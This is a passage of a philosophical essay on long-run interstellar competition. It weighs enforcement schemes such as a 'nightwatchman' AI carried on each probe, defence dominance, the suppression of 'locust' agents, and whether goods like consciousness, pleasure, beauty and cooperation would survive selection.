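Forethought's essay suggests that the window for agreement could be short, because AI would speed up invention so much that widespread settlement might become possible soon after machines surpass human abilities. The launches would need only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread settlement to keep options open, but that would require an agreement, which one early launch could break. The Outer Space Treaty is a start. It limits states' territorial expansion in space and requires oversight of private missions, as Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, but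 that oversight would mean little for a mission thousands of light-years away.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson expects a future world government to notice that independent colonies would threaten its controls on population, economic competition and value drift. It would therefore be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance. The ban would have to work every time, because one sustained escape could undo all its earlier successes. If each of 1,000 colonies had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an uncontrolled expansion, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. With 10,000 colonies, it would be almost certain.

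An article in Nautilus compares policing distant space settlements to calling the police about a robbery and waiting three weeks for them to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short code: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical amounts of suffering. This "nightwatchman" would keep overwhelming power in its colony, monitor large industrial projects and computing, and stop any departing probe that lacked a copy of the nightwatchman or broke the rules against wasteful racing.

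The nightwatchman could also enforce bargains across great distances. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth runs happy minds for Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who promises to run copies of Earl in return. Without an enforcer in Andromeda, Andy could cheat for over two million years before Earl found out.

Local enforcement solves the problem of distance but doesn't remove Hanson's deadline, because a lineage that left before the rule took effect would carry no nightwatchman. The scheme also moves the problem of preserving values from the settlers to their police. Error correction could keep billions of copies of the enforcement program identical, but they would all share any bug. With ten independent designs, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flaw rises from 1% to nearly 10%, though each flaw would affect only a tenth of the colonies. Using several designs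 is therefore safer if a failure ruins only the colony where it happens, but more dangerous if a single rogue colony can destroy everybody else.

### Keeping what you already have

Under defence dominance, A could leave B unpoliced. Suppose an attacker must spend 100 times as much as the defender. If A spends a little over 1% of its territory's value on defence, B would have to spend more than the territory is worth to conquer it, however large B is. Hanson similarly assumes that frontier oases are easy to defend, so even very patient invaders would spend more on conquest than they gained.

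Size matters more if B wants A gone and doesn't care about making a profit. With 50 times A's resources, B would have enough to conquer A unless A spent more than half of its own resources on defence. So an advantage that deters an attacker seeking profit may fail against one that wants to destroy its rival.

Security also determines whether a slower grower keeps the territory it has. If A holds 100 star systems and nobody can take them, it still has 100 a billion years later, whatever B has gained elsewhere. But if A's spending on checks leaves it slightly short of weapons, B might capture one in every 1,000 of A's remaining systems each century. A would then have about 37 systems after 100,000 years and practically none after 500,000. B would probably win faster, because each captured system would add to B's strength.

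Assadi gives the historical example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans. While farmers were taking over the continents, distance and the limits of other people's ships let these islanders keep a way of life that would have lost in direct competition.

Physics gives defenders some similar protection. An essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that invaders have to slow down when they arrive. Launchers at home can accelerate the ships, but each ship must carry its own fuel for braking. If its exhaust leaves at 5% of light speed, a ship must start braking with about seven times its final mass to stop from 10% of light speed, and more than 50 times to stop from 20%. Peaceful settlers have to brake too, but they don't have to do it under attack.

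Hanson allows an exception for weapons that only destroy, which don't have to stop at their target. An attacker in Andromeda would see targets in the Milky Way as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach them. The beam could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that kept changing course. An attacker might want to destroy a system to remove a rival, or threaten to destroy it to extort concessions, even though a destroyed system is worthless to a conqueror.

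If the commenter on Carlsmith's talk is right that defence dominance in space is about 80% likely, the chance of no defensive advantage falls from 40% to 20%, which halves the illustrative bound from 14% to 7%. The 80% is one person's judgement, and Carlsmith, who says he isn't an expert on the physics, sounds surprised by how confident people are about this question. The estimate also doesn't apply to an economy of ems, where a lineage that can't pay rent on its computers can lose them, and defensive weapons wouldn't prevent that.

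Defence also doesn't protect resources that nobody has claimed yet. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if star systems are easy to defend, the first division of them could last indefinitely, whether it comes from a race, an auction or a formal scheme. A would lose whatever B reached first, but nothing after that. Easy defence therefore makes the settlement period more important and gives everyone a stronger reason to claim systems quickly.

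Even star systems that can repel an invasion may be vulnerable to disasters that start elsewhere. Stone (2025) warns in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that vacuum decay, strange matter or self-replicating machines might destroy a galactic civilization, and that the chance of someone triggering such a disaster grows with the number of independent actors. If each of 100 billion star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, the expected number of disasters would be 100. Forethought's proposal adds that a well-defended star system could torture its own inhabitants and its neighbours would be unable to intervene.

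### Rivals who don't want a deal

A locust wants to burn galaxies, so it would gain nothing from a treaty against burning them for speed. Arms control would fail for the same reason if locusts also loved building weapons, as Carlsmith imagines. A locust might still respect a border if war would leave it with less to burn, but only while its neighbours were strong enough to make war unattractive. Their own restraint would not persuade it to hold back, and Carlsmith compares trying to cooperate with a locust to trying to cooperate with a leopard.

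His alternative is to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful enough to matter. This could mean banning their creation and limiting settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power. The authorities would need great foresight and would have to watch themselves, since an agency that wants power to enforce the rules may come to want it for its own sake. Carlsmith also points out that selection happens at many levels, and he is unsure whether anyone could stop all of it, or what that would mean.

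Trying to find the locusts could do great harm. Suppose 1,000 lineages out of a billion are locust-like, and a test catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 990 locusts and about ten million innocent lineages. An authority that suppressed every flagged lineage would be a tyranny, even with good intentions. It could instead limit how fast anyone expanded, but that would restrict every ambitious lineage, including those that wanted room for concert halls.

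Carlsmith likens this kind of control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He warns that people who call for control tend to picture the ideal version and may get a totalitarian one. A less brutal authority could still behave like a guild or a monopoly, suppressing newcomers until experiment, discovery and growth stopped. For example, it might preserve a music lover's values perfectly while preventing anyone from ever composing a new kind of music.

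Competition now limits some of these failures. Bostrom observes that a badly run state may fall behind its rivals, lose people to them, or learn from their example. A singleton would have no rivals, so it would lack these checks. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, and that its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how temporary power could become permanent. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. They could also create AI subjects designed to approve of them.

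A civilization that restrains itself might also end up weak if it ever meets aliens who kept expanding. Hanson thinks such a meeting is about a billion years away and may not matter much compared with more immediate concerns. Carlsmith suspects no aliens are within reach.

Despite these dangers, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could reduce the danger of stagnation by deliberately keeping many different societies within it. Assadi suggests that coordination among many actors may be more promising than a world government. He adds that if competition shapes history as strongly as the argument claims, people should doubt their ability to stop it by making good decisions.

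The nightwatchman's designers would probably oppose their own scheme unless someone could guarantee that the AI would enforce only its narrow code. They also suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had claimed every reachable star system and cosmic expansion had cut the galaxies off from one another. Most of the lives in the universe might come after that point, free from surveillance, but nothing would then stop the inhabitants of an isolated galaxy from filling it with suffering.

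## Would a world shaped by this competition contain anything worth having?

Controls strong enough to prevent the race could produce a tyranny, so it matters how bad the race itself would be. Carlsmith sets out the reasoning behind fears like Bostrom's of a future without happiness or conscious experience. Power wins competitions, and power isn't the same as goodness. An agent that can give up some goodness for more power improves its chances by doing so, and goodness therefore loses out if the competition is intense and lasts long enough.

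Carlsmith doesn't define goodness precisely, but his examples include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether any of these would survive, though that is a question of fact. Even people who agreed on all the facts could disagree about how much the surviving goods would be worth, because that is a moral question.

### What links power to goodness

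In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Carlsmith imagines a company that gives its staff only as much holiday as makes them most productive. If that is ten days a year, a company that gives five gains by giving more, so competition benefits workers up to the tenth day. But a company that gives 20 loses business to one that gives ten. If somebody then builds a digital worker that never needs rest, competition eliminates the ten days too.

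Something good can survive competition even if it is not the same as power. Selection removes it only if it uses resources or hinders the agents that have it, and if competitors can get the same benefits with fewer resources or less hindrance. If a trait doesn't affect success, selection neither preserves nor removes it, so whether it lasts depends on random drift or on what designers want.

Even if power and goodness are only loosely linked, the most powerful minds could still be unusually good. Suppose designers produce a million possible minds and score each for power and for goodness, with both sets of scores following a bell curve. If the correlation between the scores is 0.5, the most powerful mind will on average be about as good as the one that ranks 7,500th for goodness, which is far better than a typical mind but well short of the best. The pessimists are right only if the link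 weakens or reverses among the most powerful minds, or if most possible minds have so little goodness that even an unusually good one has hardly any.

Intelligence might tie competitive success more closely to value. If moral realism is right, some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, and minds clever enough to cross galaxies might discover those truths and act on them. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith responds by imagining a branch of mathematics in which false beliefs make a mind more powerful. Selection for general intelligence would favour getting the mathematics right. But strong selection for power could produce minds that reasoned well everywhere except in that branch, or that knew the truth but were too weak-willed to act on it. The same could happen with moral knowledge, though if competition ended early enough, the winners might still care about the moral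 truths they knew.

The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went much further and saw evolution as progress towards union with God. Carlsmith, who didn't like Teilhard's book, recalls him dismissing the danger of a fatal asteroid on the grounds that God clearly wanted humanity to reach that union.

### Intelligence, consciousness and pleasure

Intelligence would probably survive this competition. Carlsmith expects even locust-like winners to be superintelligent and to go on learning, because agents that spread between galaxies have to build excellent spaceships. Real locusts, by contrast, strip a field without planning for the next one, and a cancer dies with its host. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence might find it more efficient to release a mindless blight in each galaxy. Carlsmith agreed that this could happen, but thought clever rivals or unfamiliar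 problems would eventually favour intelligence.

Consciousness might come with that intelligence. It may arise in any agent that models itself and its surroundings and can examine its own thoughts, which the winners would probably need to do. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith adds that if consciousness evolved because it helped brains solve problems, machines that face similar problems might develop it too.

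But consciousness might be only one of several solutions, or a by-product that never helped. He compares the builders of AI to somebody who doesn't understand flight and builds a winged machine that looks like a bird. It probably won't fly, because flight depends on specific features and the builder doesn't know which ones. An em would inherit consciousness from a human brain, but a mind designed from scratch might never have it, even if consciousness used no resources.

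Pleasure could survive if it comes from agents getting what they want, since a competitive world would be full of agents that want things. Carlsmith finds this argument less convincing than the one for consciousness. Animals also learn from pleasure which actions to repeat, but a signal that nobody feels might work equally well, and fear might make a worker try just as hard.

### Beauty and diversity

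Some people hope that beauty comes with good design, as it seems to in a gazelle. Carlsmith is doubtful, since missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only "okay". In the Forethought interview, he expects the winners' technology to be intricate because it would have to handle many different tasks, but he thinks it might still be grey.

A reader of Millidge's *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, the LessWrong version of the 2025 keynote, recalls an old dispute that shows how a more efficient substitute could replace art. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI that aimed to compress what it sensed into shorter descriptions would do science and create art. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that it could do far better by building a device that encrypted an endless row of zeros and then revealed the key. With the key, the AI could compress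 what had looked like noise to almost nothing. Art may serve that aim better than doing nothing, but it is far from the best method.

There is more evidence that diversity would survive. Millidge points out that no single super-plankton has replaced the rest, even though plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be the best at everything. Each species also creates openings for others, and any type that becomes very common makes a good target. If 90% of ems used the same security software, a thief who learned to defeat it could rob all of those ems, and the ems with unusual software would have an advantage.

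The pressures toward variety are weaker where everybody faces the same task. At the leading edge of a settlement race, Hanson expects colonists to choose similar oases, stay for similar lengths of time and launch similar seeds, because colonists who used slower methods have already fallen behind. He expects more variety farther back, perhaps including parasites and predators that live off the other colonists.

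Diverse methods also don't guarantee diverse values. Plankton presumably have no values, as Millidge admits, and many kinds of mining robot might all serve the same desire for growth. But selection may not determine everything. Hanson doesn't try to predict his colonists' music, art or fiction, and he suggests they might build group identities around differences in strategy that we would hardly notice.

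### Does cooperation need equals?

Millidge traces feelings as well as moral rules to harsh competition. Friends help each other through hard times, while play and curiosity lead animals to try new things. Even anger and envy are useful, since anger makes people punish cheats and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Animals have evolved cooperation many times, so societies of AIs might develop similar values. One reader of Millidge's post replies that evolution could have met the same needs with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

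Another commenter distinguishes caring about a friend from having learned that friendly behaviour is useful. People quickly drop habits they learned for their usefulness when circumstances change, just as someone who puts on high heels soon learns a new way to walk. An agent that was friendly only because friendliness was useful would betray its allies once betrayal became more useful. The commenter doesn't count that as friendship, and thinks a sufficiently strategic AI could work out when to cooperate, explore or play without any drive to do so.

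Competition might still favor real affection if it made an agent easier to trust, but AIs could have other reasons to trust one another. Millidge notes that a pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would seize the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. AIs might also read one another's thoughts or merge into a single mind. If nobody could cheat, the feelings that now protect people against cheats would be of little use.

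Another reader asks whether competition has produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and finds humans' treatment of other species discouraging. Tomasik makes a similar distinction. He expects powerful agents to keep helping others who can return the favour, perhaps more than they do now, but he is unsure whether compassion will survive for those who can't, such as animals or small programs that suffer inside larger ones.

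Cooperation doesn't require exact equality. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any other agent from being more powerful than all the others combined. Suppose one agent has ten units of strength and 20 others have one each. It could beat any of them alone but not all of them together, so it has a reason to treat them fairly. A being with a thousandth of a unit doesn't have this protection, because it would add almost nothing to either side.

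Weak agents may also get a small share. One commenter suggests that if two minds merge and one has 1% of the bargaining power, the merged mind could give 1% of its concern to what the weaker one wanted. This works only while the weaker mind has something to bargain with, because a stronger mind that could take everything it owned at little risk would not need to offer it anything.

The link between cooperation and goodness depends partly on who can affect whom. One participant in the discussion grants that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that even widespread cooperation might exclude humans. The cooperating agents might also feel nothing. Corporations keep agreements and build reputations, but one commenter doesn't care about a corporation for its own sake and says that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

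### Hard lives and suffering

Hanson is more hopeful about lives at the frontier. He expects them to be as tough as those of most wild animals, or of humans who lived close to subsistence, with little to spare for luxuries. But he writes that the colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives", because hard competition is all they have ever known. He doesn't argue for this at length, but human history gives it some support, since most people before industrialization were poor and few of us would say that all their lives were worthless.

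Those people had human emotions, but Hanson's colonists might not. Hanson says it is hard to predict what kinds of mind they would have, and he imagines some made of millions of parts. His hopeful remark applies to colonists who can feel happiness, but his model of the race doesn't ensure that they can.

Tomasik blames Darwinian competition for all the suffering the world has seen so far. Pain evolved to teach animals to avoid whatever had harmed them before. But he thinks ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering. A unified government might allow simulations of Earth's evolution, which would recreate its misery, perhaps on an astronomical scale. People might also use programs that learn through punishment and suffer from it, although without rivals they would be under less pressure to make those programs learn as fast as possible. On the whole, he is more optimistic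 about a future without Darwinian competition, but he expects it to be far from ideal.

Better reasoning might reduce suffering with or without competition. Tomasik explains that intelligence can replace trial and error. For example, nobody needs to try many values of x to find where 2 + x − x² is highest, because calculus gives x = ½ directly. Similarly, a mind that can work out what will harm it has less need to learn from pain, so even a ruthless competitor might find punishment wasteful. But he also notes that when animals became able to imagine the future, they could suffer from fear of things that hadn't happened. A mind that plans far ahead might suffer in the same way.

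### How to judge what survives

People who agree on every fact about a competitive world can still judge it differently. Suppose it supports a trillion conscious workers. 900 billion have modestly happy lives, and the other 100 billion have lives as far below neutral as the happy ones are above it. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy one as −1, the total is +800 billion. If unhappiness gets ten times as much weight, the total is −100 billion. Neither total matters to someone who cares only about whether music survives.

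A similar disagreement came up at Carlsmith's talk, when an audience member suggested that competition can reward goodness, because companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money. Unconscious agents that wanted only staples or paperclips could trade with one another very successfully. Somebody who wants any agent's preferences satisfied would approve of their economy, but somebody who wants conscious beings to exist would not.

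Whether those agents are conscious might not be a purely factual question either. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith considers the view that consciousness, like life, is a name for a collection of physical features and not a further fact about them. On that view, someone could know everything about how a machine works and still have to decide whether it counts as conscious. He compares this to someone who wants to maximize the sounds that trees make. For that person, whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it is more than a question of words. Carlsmith takes this view of consciousness seriously, but finds it hard to believe about himself.

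Carlsmith argues that we shouldn't trust competition just because it produced us. In his example, a small fish has created a middle-sized fish, which is now deciding whether to create a big fish that will eat it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process has gone this far and still want it to stop.

The origin of a moral view doesn't show that it is wrong, either. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the wish to protect shared human values from competition as the usual view of foragers. It suggests that weak selection has let rich societies drift back towards such attitudes. If so, fewer people would probably hold these attitudes in a harsher world, but the attitudes could still be right.

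A future isn't bad just because its values are unfamiliar. Carlsmith calls present morality incoherent and wants it to change deeply. When someone at his talk asked whether the winners might have valuable things that nobody today would think to list, he thought it possible but saw little reason to expect anything so specific to appear by accident. He compares a locust-like future to nature, about which people already have mixed feelings. He still thinks unrestrained competition is likely enough to turn out very badly that we shouldn't simply let it run.

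Hanson neither recommends nor warns against his frontier. He can imagine better and worse worlds, so his attitude depends on which alternatives are realistic. A hard but happy frontier might look attractive compared with a permanent tyranny that kept its subjects miserable, but it would look much less attractive compared with an agreement that left the same colonists time for music.
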